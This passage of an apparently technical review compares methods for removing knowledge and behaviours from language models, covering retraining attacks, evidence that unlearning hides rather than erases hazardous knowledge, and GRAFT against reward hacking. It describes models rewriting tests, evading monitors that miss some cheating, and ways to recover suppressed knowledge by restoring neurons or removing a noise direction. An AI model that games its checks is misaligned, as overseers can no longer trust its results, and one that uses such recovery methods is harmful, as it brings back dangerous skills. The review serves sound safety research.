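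Cloud and colleagues report the loss directly after the deletion and then after both the repair and the retraining, so it is unclear how much of the capability ordinary text had already restored and how much the two virology documents added. Without a filtered or RMU version for comparison, it is also unclear whether the remaining 0.182 is more than another method would have achieved. The result is encouraging evidence that routing can work at this size, but it only weakly supports the claim that the capability would stay removed.

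### GRAM after retraining on stories

Roland and colleagues compared more methods under the same conditions. In the experiment on children's stories, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 stories from every topic it should have lost. The table gives compute ratios before and after this fine-tuning. The last column shows what share of the gap between the initial forget ratio and the baseline's ratio of 1 the model closed.

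| Method | Core | Forget, before | Forget, after | Distance regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| Fully fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 30% |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 6% |

MaxEnt regained nearly all of what it had lost, while GRAM regained about as much as the filtered models. The differences between GRAM and filtering are well within the uncertainty of three runs. MaxEnt's ratios are less certain, at ±0.05 or ±0.06, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between MaxEnt and the other two methods.

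DEMix regained the least. The column on core data shows that it had barely learned to write stories, so it had little to build on when the attacker tried to teach it the missing topics. A low score after retraining can therefore come from a poor model. The two methods that fine-tune a filtered base also scored lower than GRAM after retraining, but they too were weaker on core stories, which may account for some of their apparent robustness.

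GRAM's settings had a large effect. The forget ratio after retraining was 0.78 when the core learned from none of the restricted stories and 0.97, almost as high as MaxEnt's, when it learned from all of them. The developer had deleted the modules in both cases, so deletion alone does not make the removal last. The core must also have learned little from the restricted text, and a developer who lets it learn more to improve general performance gives up some of this protection.

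The probability of training the modules on ordinary stories mattered less. As it rose from 0 to 1, the forget ratio after retraining fell from 0.90 to 0.83. GRAM also remained effective when Roland and colleagues raised the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20. The forget ratios after retraining were between 0.71 and 0.84, lower than the ratios for topics the model was meant to keep.

### GRAM on dual-use text, and the effect of size

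For the models trained on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, the attack used 512 sequences (about 0.5 million tokens) from each missing domain. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, this was 1.3% of the domain's training text. Roland and colleagues allowed up to 200 passes through these sequences, stopped when the loss on held-out text no longer improved, and reported the best result.

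MaxEnt's low forget ratio made it look effective before this retraining, but the retraining reversed most of its effect. The ratio was therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge MaxEnt had removed. GRAM and the adapters resisted retraining about as well as filtering did.

Roland and colleagues' comparison is fairer to post-hoc unlearning than the SGTM test in one respect. They ran MaxEnt for 2,000 steps on each combination of domains and searched for a suitable learning rate and retain weight each time. Poor settings are therefore less likely to explain MaxEnt's failure, although the settings that best balance forgetting and retention at first may not be the ones that make the removal most resistant to retraining.

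In the series of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, retraining restored less of the removed knowledge as model size increased. With all three methods (filtering, adapters and GRAM), the forget ratio after retraining was high in the small models and closer to its value before retraining in the larger ones. At the largest sizes, retraining restored little of the removed knowledge.

Part of this trend comes from the test's design, because the attacker always had the same half-million tokens while the original training text grew with the model. At 50 million parameters, each restricted domain had about 2.4 million tokens, so the attack text was more than a fifth of what the baseline was trained on in that domain. At 5 billion parameters, each domain had about 250 million tokens, and the attack text was only 0.2% of that. The trend that Roland and colleagues measured therefore applies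 to an attacker with a fixed collection of documents, not to one who could collect more text for a more valuable model. The experiment did not test how well the larger models would resist an attack that grew with them.

### What the tests leave open

A retraining test can serve two purposes, which require different amounts of training. A test for knowledge remaining in the weights should use a small amount of text, which can restore access to existing knowledge but cannot teach a whole field. GRAM's half-million tokens suit this purpose. A test of how long a released model would withstand a determined attacker should continue until the capability returns or further training becomes prohibitively expensive. Only the SGTM test did this for a masked model, using one with 254 million parameters that had lost ordinary biology knowledge. Roland and colleagues say their training budget represents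 a limited adversary.

Attackers can also vary how they retrain a model, which is why Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against many different attacks. The masking studies describe one basic retraining procedure for each experiment. A masked or filtered model that resists that procedure might relearn quickly under another, and the ranking of the removal methods could change.

A more serious gap is that each comparison includes only one post-hoc unlearning method, RMU in the SGTM and ERA experiments and MaxEnt in the GRAM experiments. The GRAM appendices add DEMix and two ways of fine-tuning a filtered model, but no second post-hoc method. None of the three comparisons includes TAR or the distillation of an unlearned model. Masking's sevenfold advantage is therefore over RMU, a well-known method that retraining was already known to defeat. It is unknown whether masking also withstands retraining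 longer than post-hoc methods designed to resist it.

Cloud is an author of all three masking studies, so they are not fully independent of one another. In these studies and in *Deep Ignorance*, a larger study of filtered models by a different group, capabilities were slower to restore when text had been kept away from the parameters than when the capability had been suppressed later. *Deep Ignorance* is the stronger evidence for the durability of filtering itself.

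Resistance to retraining also depends on the attacker not having the removed parameters. Roland and colleagues found that turning a GRAM module's contribution back up from zero to one restored capability in its domain to the baseline's level without any training. A developer who serves several kinds of user from one copy of the model therefore has to keep unauthorized users from accessing the modules. A developer who publishes the weights has to delete the modules first.

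The capability might return even without an attacker. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks brought back knowledge that post-hoc unlearning had suppressed. Masked models should be less exposed to this if their remaining weights hold little of the subject, but the SGTM and GRAM experiments retrained them on the missing material rather than on unrelated tasks.

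## Whether unlearned models still hold the knowledge

A retraining test adds information to the model it is meant to measure. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues found that some tests add so much that they may teach the model the subject again, and that results vary considerably between tasks. Researchers can avoid reteaching the model by leaving the removed material out of the test and either questioning the model in other ways or examining its intermediate computations.

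Neither approach can prove that knowledge has been removed. A model that states a fact nobody supplied, and that would be hard to guess, must hold that fact in its weights. But if the model doesn't state the fact, the knowledge may be gone, or the researchers may not have found the right way to ask.

### Asking in other ways

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how well unlearning holds up when the questions vary (*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, 2026). They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, about all 200 invented authors in TOFU. They then made it forget two of them, using four fine-tuning methods in turn: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO) and AltPO (which also rewards the model for plausible alternative answers).

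TOFU has 40 questions about these two authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles and revised the versions that failed. It changed the wording or the format, placed the question in a fictional or official-sounding setting, or turned it into a passage to complete. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

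The table compares the recovery rates with forget quality, a standard TOFU measure. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model's behaviour on the forgotten authors resembles that of a model that never learned about them.

| Model | Forget quality | Recovery, all styles | Recovery, multiple choice | Recovery, text to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
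| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

The model had a recovery rate of 87.5% before unlearning. After unlearning, RMU had the highest rate, 84.3%, and the lowest forget quality. The three methods that looked nearly perfect on the standard measure had rates of 73 to 75%, much closer to the original model's rate than to zero.

Gupta and colleagues compare these rates with the model's rates before unlearning, but a model that never learned about the two authors would be a more useful comparison. Such a model would still get some answers right by guessing. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model might guess from the name.

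The scoring also accepted some wrong answers. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing their scores and agreed with the automatic decision on seven. When asked what Al-Kuwaiti's parents did, the SimNPO model gave their jobs as architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer. The reply closely followed the form of the correct answer, and the judge gave it 0.74. Such errors matter especially for NPO and related methods, because Zhang and colleagues suspected that NPO with a retain term removes the facts from an answer but preserves its form.

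Guesses and lenient scoring are unlikely to explain all the recoveries. In the sample checked by hand, one model repeated almost word for word a long answer about how an author's parents had shaped his style, and another named the French literary prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won. If most recoveries were guesses, the same easy questions should have produced recoveries under every method, but the correlation in scores between any two methods was at most 0.29 across the 320 combinations of question and style. Errors by the judge would also lower this correlation. The unlearned models almost certainly kept some of the facts, but the recovery rates overstate how many.

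Changing the questions does not necessarily change which method looks best. In *BLADE*, the rankings on paraphrased and restructured TOFU questions were consistent with the standard rankings, and RMU came last on both measures in the table above. But a stable ranking doesn't show that any method removed the knowledge, because all of them could still leave facts recoverable.

Gupta and colleagues also put the questions to the four models in seven other languages, without the strategic framing. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) passed a threshold for word overlap with the correct answer. This rate is not comparable with those for the strategically framed questions, because the measure was different too. Without the original model's rate on the same translations, it is unclear whether the unlearning carried over to other languages or the model answered less well in them anyway.

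### Ranking the answers

WMDP uses multiple choice, the format that recovered the least in this experiment. To do well, a model must know the answer, match it to the right letter and produce that letter. An unlearning method could disrupt the last two steps and leave the knowledge in place.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked for knowledge that such a test would miss. They used WMDP's cybersecurity questions to study public models to which other developers had applied unlearning. They concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

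According to the news site Infobae, researchers examined 23 models whose scores on the standard test had fallen towards chance. They compared the probability each model gave to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

If a model knows the answers to 27% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will get about 45% right, and two in five of those correct answers will be lucky guesses. If it kept all its knowledge after unlearning but guessed afresh, it would rank the correct answer first on about 70% of the questions it had previously got right. If it lost all its knowledge, the figure would be 25%. Ranking the correct answer first on more than half of those questions would suggest that much of the knowledge remained. A model without the knowledge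 might still do better than 25%, because it could recognise that some options are implausible. Testing a model trained on filtered data would show how much better.

The result agrees with Deeb and Roger's retraining tests, which recovered most of the lost accuracy on facts the attacker had not supplied. The new measurement doesn't require retraining. Shone and Dunlap also looked inside the models and found two ways in which unlearning had lowered the scores.

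### Noise triggered by one subject

Earlier research on RMU had found one of these mechanisms. RMU's objective pulls the activations for forget text towards a fixed random point. In 2024, researchers gave hazardous prompts to the original Zephyr-7B and to a version that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity through RMU. The two models' activations began to differ sharply at the layer where RMU applies its objective, and the RMU model's activations also became much larger there. Whenever the text concerned a hazardous subject, the RMU model added a large, meaningless vector to its activations and produced gibberish.

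The researchers then removed the noise. They estimated its direction from the difference between the two models' average activations on hazardous prompts, and blocked that direction throughout the network:

h′ = h − (h · û) û

Here h is the signal at some point in the network, û is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the noise, and h · û measures how far the signal extends in that direction. Suppose the signal is (2, 1) and û is (0, 1). If RMU adds 10 in this direction, the signal becomes (2, 11). The formula turns this into (2, 0), which keeps the first number but loses the original 1 in the second. A real signal has thousands of numbers, so losing one direction should do less harm.

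Blocking the noise that RMU had added made the model coherent again on hazardous prompts. It also restored about 71% of the accuracy lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% of that lost on its cybersecurity questions, so RMU had hidden much of the knowledge behind noise. The researchers suggested that the remaining loss occurred because RMU had also redirected neurons that used to contribute to correct answers, which blocking the noise would not reverse. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive. The work took only a few days and covered one model.

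Shone and Dunlap found a similar pattern in the newer models. According to Infobae, certain neurons responded to cybersecurity text 20 to 100 times more strongly after unlearning, but still responded weakly to other text. This activity disrupted the computation of the answer without erasing the knowledge. The methods with the best results on the standard test worked this way. RMU does not appear among the study's methods in any of the press reports, so its 2024 result is only a precedent for this finding.

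Shone and Dunlap compare this mechanism to a backdoor, with cybersecurity text as the trigger and a loss of competence as the effect. The comparison also fits the earlier finding that a single token from the forget data can make an RMU model misbehave on a harmless question.

The WMDP benchmark may favour methods that disrupt the model over methods that erase knowledge. The developer trains the model to forget a collection of texts, then tests it on questions that the training did not include. A method that erased only the facts in those texts would do poorly on the benchmark, because the model would still know many of the tested facts. Disrupting the model whenever it recognises cybersecurity text will make it do worse on every question, including those about facts the texts never mention. Infobae reports that the researchers similarly concluded that a technique that truly erased the information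 might not do well on current tests.

Li and colleagues designed WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to compare unlearning methods. These purposes conflict if developers choose methods mainly by their WMDP scores, because developers will then tend to prefer methods that respond to the subject as a whole, whether or not they remove any facts. A low score will then be weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

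### Answers suppressed near the output

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO train the model against the forget text, while TAR trains it against simulated attempts to restore the knowledge. Infobae reports a different pattern in these models, which seemed to compute the correct answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end. The damage also affected text unrelated to cybersecurity.

According to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the four methods strengthened a group of neurons that had already been active on all kinds of text. Most became 3 to 50 times stronger, and under TAR the increase reached several hundred times. These neurons add to the signal whatever the subject, which would explain why the damage spread so widely.

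| | Triggered noise | Late suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Text that activates the strengthened neurons | Mainly cybersecurity | All kinds |
| Increase in their activity | 20 to 100 times | 3 to 50 times, several hundred under TAR |
| Effect on the answer | Noise disrupts its computation | The model computes it, then suppresses it |
| Effect on other text | Small | Damage similar to that on cybersecurity text |

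Late suppression also helps explain some earlier results. Patil and colleagues recovered facts from the middle layers of models edited with ROME and MEMIT, although the final output no longer showed them. These methods change weights very differently from NPO, so more than one family of methods can hide knowledge this way. These findings also suggest that a developer who trains only on the final output may leave earlier stages of the computation largely intact.

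Shone and Dunlap also tried to reverse the unlearning. Each model had about 460,000 MLP neurons. According to 新智元, after they restored only a few dozen of these to their earlier state in several models, some suppressed answers ranked first again. Infobae reports that restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so making the model slightly more like the original does not by itself explain the recovery.

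For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the activations, much as in the RMU experiment, raised the share of questions on which the correct answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is strong evidence that the models still held the knowledge, because removing one direction cannot supply thousands of cybersecurity facts.

The restored neurons had probably been blocking access to facts stored elsewhere, rather than storing the missing facts themselves. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, yet restoring a few dozen neurons out of 460,000 can bring back a variety of answers.

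The companion post also gives an example of why those facts are hard to erase afterwards. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron near the output helps the model produce "John" both when it names John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it says who wrote one of the Gospels. Deleting this neuron to remove a fact about password cracking might also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible. Adding noise on cybersecurity text avoids this conflict because the neuron can still work normally on religious text.

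### What a correct answer shows

When a model consistently ranks correct answers first, its weights must still contain information about them. But carrying out an attack takes more than picking the right answer from a few options, so the model may still be unable to help anyone do it. According to Infobae, the researchers did not test whether the models could give such help.

The reversal experiments are also better evidence about whether the knowledge is still stored than about the danger from an attacker. Returning neurons to their earlier state requires the original model, and anyone with that model has no reason to repair the unlearned copy. The 2024 study also used the original model to estimate the direction of RMU's noise. An attacker without the original would have to find the right neurons or direction another way. This may be possible, since strongly overactive neurons are conspicuous,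 but these experiments do not show how difficult it would be.

How much protection hiding knowledge offers depends on the attacker's access. A person who can only send messages to a model cannot restore its neurons, so noise that turns every answer on a subject into gibberish may be an effective barrier. The results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that such barriers can fail when someone varies the questions, but they tested invented biographies, not cybersecurity. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can examine or change the model's activations, so it matters much more whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden.

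Nine of the 23 models ranked the correct answer first on half or fewer of the relevant questions. Some may have lost more of the knowledge than the other 14 did. In others, the knowledge may still be present but hidden well enough to affect this test too, since noise can disturb the probability of an answer's text as well as the choice of a letter. The K-FADE and CUT results support this second explanation. If their percentages refer to the same set of questions, these models were below 50% before the researchers removed the direction, so they would be among the nine. The count of 14 would then understate how many models still held the knowledge.

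The study covers one subject, one benchmark and only the copies that developers had released. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, points out that the study does not prove that full removal is impossible.

### The same measurements on gradient-masked models

Shone and Dunlap's count covers only models unlearned after training, so it does not apply to SGTM or GRAM. The evidence for those two methods comes mainly from loss and retraining. Some studies have also taken measurements inside networks trained with gradient masking. Shilov and colleagues compared the gradients in the kept and removable parts of a bilingual model, and Cloud and colleagues trained a decoder on half of their digit network. Neither measurement shows whether a language model trained this way still ranks a removed fact above the alternatives.

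There is good reason to expect gradient masking to leave less hidden knowledge than post-hoc unlearning. Post-hoc methods reward the model for doing badly on the forget text or for producing distorted activations, which it can do by suppressing the knowledge without removing it. SGTM and GRAM train the model to predict the forget text correctly throughout, then delete some of the model's parameters, so the remaining parameters are never rewarded for suppressing knowledge. ERA is an exception when it uses negative learning rates.

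Gradient masking can still leave knowledge in the parameters that remain after a module is deleted. The loss measured after deletion cannot show whether GRAM's core lacks a fact or only needed the deleted module to express it.

A ranking test could help settle the question. Researchers could have a GRAM model rank possible answers to a set of questions with its cybersecurity module on and then off. They would give a filtered model the same test to see how many answers it could infer or guess. If the GRAM model without its module ranked the correct answer first for many more questions than the filtered model did, its core would still hold knowledge that the loss had not revealed. If the two did equally well, researchers could check whether the middle layers contain correct answers that the final layers fail to pass on.

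Such a test might suit small masked models better than ordinary WMDP questions, because a model can assign a probability to text without following instructions or matching answers with letters. The retraining experiments on filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters already used a text-completion version of WMDP's biology questions. The smallest models would need simpler questions about facts that appear often enough in the training data for the unmasked model to learn them.

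The results would still need to be paired with a retraining test, because a fact might remain in a form that none of these measurements detects but that a few steps of fine-tuning would restore. Looking inside a model can, however, help explain a high loss. Two models may predict cybersecurity text equally badly, one because it lacks the facts and the other because a few neurons disrupt its predictions.

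### Information in the prompt

A model that holds none of the hazardous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it in the prompt. Text in the prompt affects the model's activations directly, so the information does not have to be in its weights. The model can summarise a new document, answer questions about it, explain its terms and apply its methods to another case. Developers try to preserve these general abilities when they remove a subject. The better they succeed, the better the model will be at using material from that subject when it appears in the prompt.

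This limit applies to gradient masking, unlearning and filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues observed it in their filtered models. Perfect labels would not remove it, because labels affect only what the model learns during training.

Removal can still make misuse harder, because a person who has to supply the missing information must find it, recognise that it is relevant and judge whether it is accurate. A novice may be unable to do this, and some of the information may not be public. An expert who already has the right documents may need only the model's general ability to reason about them. Removal therefore provides more protection when the main difficulty is finding the information rather than using it.

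Noise triggered by a subject could have an advantage over real removal here. A model that breaks down whenever it processes cybersecurity text may also break down when the user supplies that text, whereas a filtered model can read it normally. But the noise would also make the model useless for legitimate security work, and someone with access to the weights might be able to disable the noise. A developer who wants to restrict what a model does with new information has to control its inputs and outputs as well as what it learns.

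## Removing unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning

A developer may want to remove a behaviour from a model rather than knowledge. Many language models go through reinforcement learning (RL) after their original training. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the program gives some bad attempts a high score, the model learns to produce them, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model may rewrite the tests its code has to pass instead of solving the problem.

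Incomplete labels do more harm in RL than in ordinary training, because in RL the model's own attempts are the training data. If a form of cheating earns a high reward and escapes detection, the model cheats that way more often, so more of its later training data contain that cheating. In a fixed collection of text, the number of unlabelled hazardous documents stays the same whatever the model learns.

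Removal here also targets a disposition rather than a capability. Cloud and colleagues define a capability as the processing a model needs for a behaviour, and a disposition as what determines whether it engages in that behaviour. A model that has stopped rewriting tests can still write one that always passes. Cloud and colleagues expect dispositions to be easier to separate than capabilities where good and bad behaviour require the same skills, as in security research and hacking.

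### The gridworld experiment

The 2024 work on gradient routing included a first, very small experiment of this kind. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, and the episode ended when it reached either of two squares, Diamond or Ghost. The researchers wanted it to go to Diamond and not to Ghost. At the start of each episode, a random draw decided whether each square was under oversight, and the agent could see the result. The training program could tell which of the two squares the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight.

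An obvious approach is to give a reward of −1 for reaching Ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching either square in any other case. An agent trained this way learned to avoid Ghost under oversight, but to go to it without oversight when it was nearby.

For gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues rewarded both squares equally and built the agent from two modules and a gate:

output = Γ · E_Diamond + (1 − Γ) · E_Ghost

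E_Diamond and E_Ghost are the outputs of the modules, and Γ is a number between 0 and 1 that a third network, the gate, computes from the state of the grid. When the program could identify the square, only the matching module learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favour that module. All other episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers fixed Γ at 1, which switched off the Ghost module.

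With 5% of squares under oversight, this agent did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. Filtering, which trained only on episodes with a known outcome, failed to learn the best route to Diamond when oversight was below 40%. The baselines improved at higher levels largely because a larger share of the test grids was under oversight, so their improvement is little evidence of how they behave without it.

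Switching off the Ghost module removed the agent's tendency to seek Ghost, but no part of the training had taught it to avoid Ghost, so it still walked onto Ghost when Ghost lay on the shortest path to Diamond. For this reason, an agent that could identify every final square in training, but trained on fewer episodes, eventually scored higher, although at 10% oversight it needed three to four times as many steps to catch up. The separation also depended on the gate. When the researchers mixed the two modules equally throughout, they specialised early on, but on average the effect faded.

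### Why penalties and filters can teach concealment

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, published in October 2026 and co-supervised by Cloud, extended this idea to language models with a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). The labels come from a monitor, a program that flags attempts in which it detects cheating. The monitors in the RL experiments always miss certain forms of cheating, whereas the earlier masking experiments hid labels at random.

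In one of the test environments, the model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, but a fault in the reward adds 0.1 for certain emphatic words. The monitor flags "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but misses "indeed". The table shows how three training methods treat the same answers.

| Answer | Reward | Reward with penalty | Filtering | GRAFT |
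|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow | 1.0 | 1.0 | Keeps it | Updates both adapters |
| A banana is actually yellow | 1.1 | −8.9 | Discards it | Updates only the forget adapter |
| A banana is indeed yellow | 1.1 | 1.1 | Keeps it | Updates both adapters |

With the penalty of 10 used here, "indeed" earns the highest reward of the three answers. With filtering, it earns the highest reward of those that remain, so both methods favour the form of cheating that the monitor misses. Under GRAFT, the monitor determines which parameters learn from an attempt but doesn't affect its reward. "Actually" and "indeed" therefore earn the same, and the model gains nothing by switching to the word the monitor misses. For this reason, the researchers expect that masking will not teach a model to hide what it does.

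### Two adapters on a frozen model

GRAFT freezes the original weights and adds two small MLPs of equal size to every block, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Both are active while the model makes attempts. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, while flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, which the developer deletes after training.

The researchers double the update to the forget adapter on flagged attempts. Otherwise, the model would learn more slowly from flagged attempts than from unflagged ones, and the monitor would again act as a kind of reward. They also modify the optimizer, because it normally rescales each parameter's updates and would cancel the doubling.

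GRAFT also changes how the training program scores attempts. The program uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. GRAFT leaves attempts flagged by the monitor out of that average. Suppose three of four attempts earn 1, one earns 0, and the monitor flags one of the successful ones. If the average included all four, it would be 0.75, so each success would count as +0.25 and the failure as −0.75. The flagged attempt's value doesn't reach the retain adapter, and the other three would add up to −0.25, so the adapter's training would penalize attempts more than it rewarded them. With the flagged attempt left out, the average is 0.67 and the three remaining values add up to zero.

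The retain adapter also has to work alone after the deletion, so GRAFT trains it by itself on some additional tasks, called anchor tasks. Ideally, these tasks offer no opportunity to cheat.

Low-rank adapters separated the behaviours less well than small MLPs, although the two had performed about equally in GRAM. The researchers suggest that two low-rank adapters on the same weight matrix receive similar updates from unflagged attempts and so learn similar things. In GRAM, by contrast, most of the training text had a label that determined which module was active.

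### Arithmetic puzzles with editable tests

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and the environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Each puzzle asks for an arithmetic expression that uses every number in a list once and reaches a target, such as 98 from 44, 19 and 35. The model receives a solution file and a test file, returns edited versions of both, and earns the reward if its edited solution passes its edited test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the check on which numbers it used, or by replacing the puzzle with an easier one. The monitor caught every test that always passes but no other form of cheating.

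Ordinary RL taught the model to write tests that always pass in most of its attempts, and in two of three runs its ability to solve puzzles collapsed. With a penalty for attempts the monitor flagged, the model stopped writing these tests, but in about 26% of attempts it removed the check on the numbers, and the monitor flagged none of these.

With both adapters active, up to 38% of attempts under GRAFT contained a test that always passes. With the forget adapter deleted, the model cheated in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before RL. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, it solved 79.2% of the puzzles, up from 60.2%, although the paper's text puts the average gain at about 16 percentage points. When the same two adapters were trained without masking and one was then deleted, the model solved puzzles about as well but still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the added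 parameters alone do not explain the result. The anchor tasks do not explain it either, since GRAFT did about equally well without them in this experiment.

GRAFT lost its lead in a variant where only half of the puzzles rewarded cheating, and inoculation prompting matched it on both measures. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to cheat, or a statement that cheating is acceptable, to the prompt during training and leaves it out afterwards. It needs no monitor during training and no extra parameters.

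The researchers then gave the models programming exercises that could also be solved by cheating. The paper lists each kind of cheating separately, and the totals below for ordinary RL, the penalty and anchor training add these together.

| Model | Cheating | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary RL | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| Reward penalty | 39.3% | 25.5% |
| GRAFT, both adapters | 39.6% | 27.2% |
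| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 9.9% | 31.3% |
| Trained only on the anchor tasks | 8.8% | 46.4% |

With both adapters active, the GRAFT model often wrote the expected answers to the visible tests directly into its program, which the puzzles had never rewarded. Deleting the forget adapter reduced cheating to about its original level, so the adapter had learned something broader than one way of cheating. In four of five prompt variants that differed more from the puzzles, however, the forget adapter barely increased cheating, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The comparison with the penalty also favours GRAFT somewhat, because GRAFT's anchor tasks were honest programming exercises of the same kind.

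### Blind spots in six small environments

The researchers also trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, in six toy environments, including addition, sorting and questions about cities. Depending on the environment, the model could earn extra reward by using emphatic words, flattering, repeating itself needlessly or copying the unsorted list. After training with penalties or filtering, almost all the cheating that remained was of kinds that had gone undetected. Models trained with GRAFT cheated less than those trained with any other method tested. They also did better on the tasks than the original model, but often worse than models trained with the penalty.

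In these environments, the monitor did influence some of the reward. The researchers found it hard to design separate anchor tasks for such a small model, so they used a fifth of the attempts in the same environment as anchors and penalised those that the monitor flagged. Without these anchor attempts, task performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the original model's level in another. The result therefore supports combining masking with penalties, rather than masking alone.

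GRAFT often still reduced cheating significantly when the researchers made the monitor miss 90% of the cheating it could normally detect. The kind of cheating the monitor misses may matter more than the amount. In the addition task, the monitor originally flagged answers containing "indeed" and missed those that used only other emphatic words. When the researchers reversed this, so that it flagged the second group and missed the first, the GRAFT model cheated in about 60% of cases.

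A likely reason is that the monitor then missed the most common form of cheating. Before training, about four fifths of the cheating answers in this task were of the kind it originally caught, so after the swap it would have caught only about a fifth. But the starting share can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT worked on the questions about objects, where the monitor also missed about four fifths of cheating answers at first. Ordinary RL in that environment produced "actually" as well as "indeed", so the monitor probably had many cheating answers to flag later in training. A developer can't check this in advance for a form of cheating nobody has noticed.

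Masking also fails if the model stops making honest attempts. In a harder version of the sorting task, the full model tried to cheat on every list, so the retain adapter had no correct answers to learn from. A penalty did slightly better on the task because it changed what the model attempted.

### How undetected cheating stays out

Three mechanisms could explain why GRAFT works on cheating that the monitor misses. The forget adapter may absorb some of what the model learns from unflagged cheating, as in the experiments with missing labels. It may also make unflagged cheating so probable that it causes only small updates to the retain adapter. Or the model may never discover the forms of cheating that the monitor misses, because it already earns full reward from one that the monitor detects.

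The last explanation fits the arithmetic puzzles, where undetected cheating did not emerge during GRAFT training. That experiment is therefore weak evidence that masking can remove undetected cheating once a model has learned it. Some of the toy environments are a better test, because the model cheated in undetected ways there throughout training and largely stopped after the deletion. The evidence for absorption is weak here, because in exploratory tests gradient sizes did not differ clearly between the adapters, unlike in the bilingual SGTM model.

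### Distillation into a 32-billion-parameter model

In a further experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts by stronger models at multi-step programming tasks. This was ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, so the model could not adapt its behaviour to the monitor. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and they labelled a random fifth of those. The other 90% of the recordings had no labels, and about 44% of them contained cheating.

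Each model attempted 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling it to look for ways around the intended solution. With that prompt, the GRAFT model never cheated, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on about 30% of tasks. The GRAFT model matched the filtered model's rate of correct solutions. Without the prompt, most models cheated on less than about 5% of tasks, including the two-adapter model trained without masking, which also solved more tasks correctly than the GRAFT model did. Each method had only one training run.

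The zero cheating rate is less reassuring than it looks because it is far below the perfectly filtered model's rate, so removal alone can't explain it. The frozen weights of Qwen3-32B still support cheating on request, so the retain adapter must be suppressing it, although deleting the forget adapter may also have removed something. The researchers note that refusing to look for loopholes when told to may be undesirable, because the model is not following its instructions.

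### Whether the behaviour would return

Neither the gridworld study nor the GRAFT study reports testing whether the behaviour returns with further training. Such a test could train the model on a few examples of cheating, or run more RL with the same faulty reward, which is closer to what a developer might do by accident. The original model would be the baseline.

A model that rarely cheats after the deletion may still learn to cheat if RL continues. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,599 example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. The models almost never cheated at first, but several learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps of RL, and some, including Qwen3-8B, went on to cheat in most attempts. GRAFT's puzzle experiment started from a model prepared with the same examples, and that model's original weights stayed frozen throughout. A developer who continued RL without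 the forget adapter and the mask would therefore probably see cheating emerge again. Cloud and colleagues had already warned that further training after a deletion could change an agent's disposition, and suggested using only carefully labelled data for that training.

No RL experiment also compares GRAFT with letting the model learn to cheat and then fine-tuning the behaviour away. The puzzle experiment compared it only with methods that intervene during training. Later fine-tuning would have the same blind spots if it relied on the same monitor, and it would also have to restore the puzzle-solving ability lost during ordinary RL. But ordinary RL mostly taught the one form of cheating that this monitor catches, so a short round of training on unflagged, correct solutions might have worked well. It is therefore unclear how much of GRAFT's benefit requires masking from the start.

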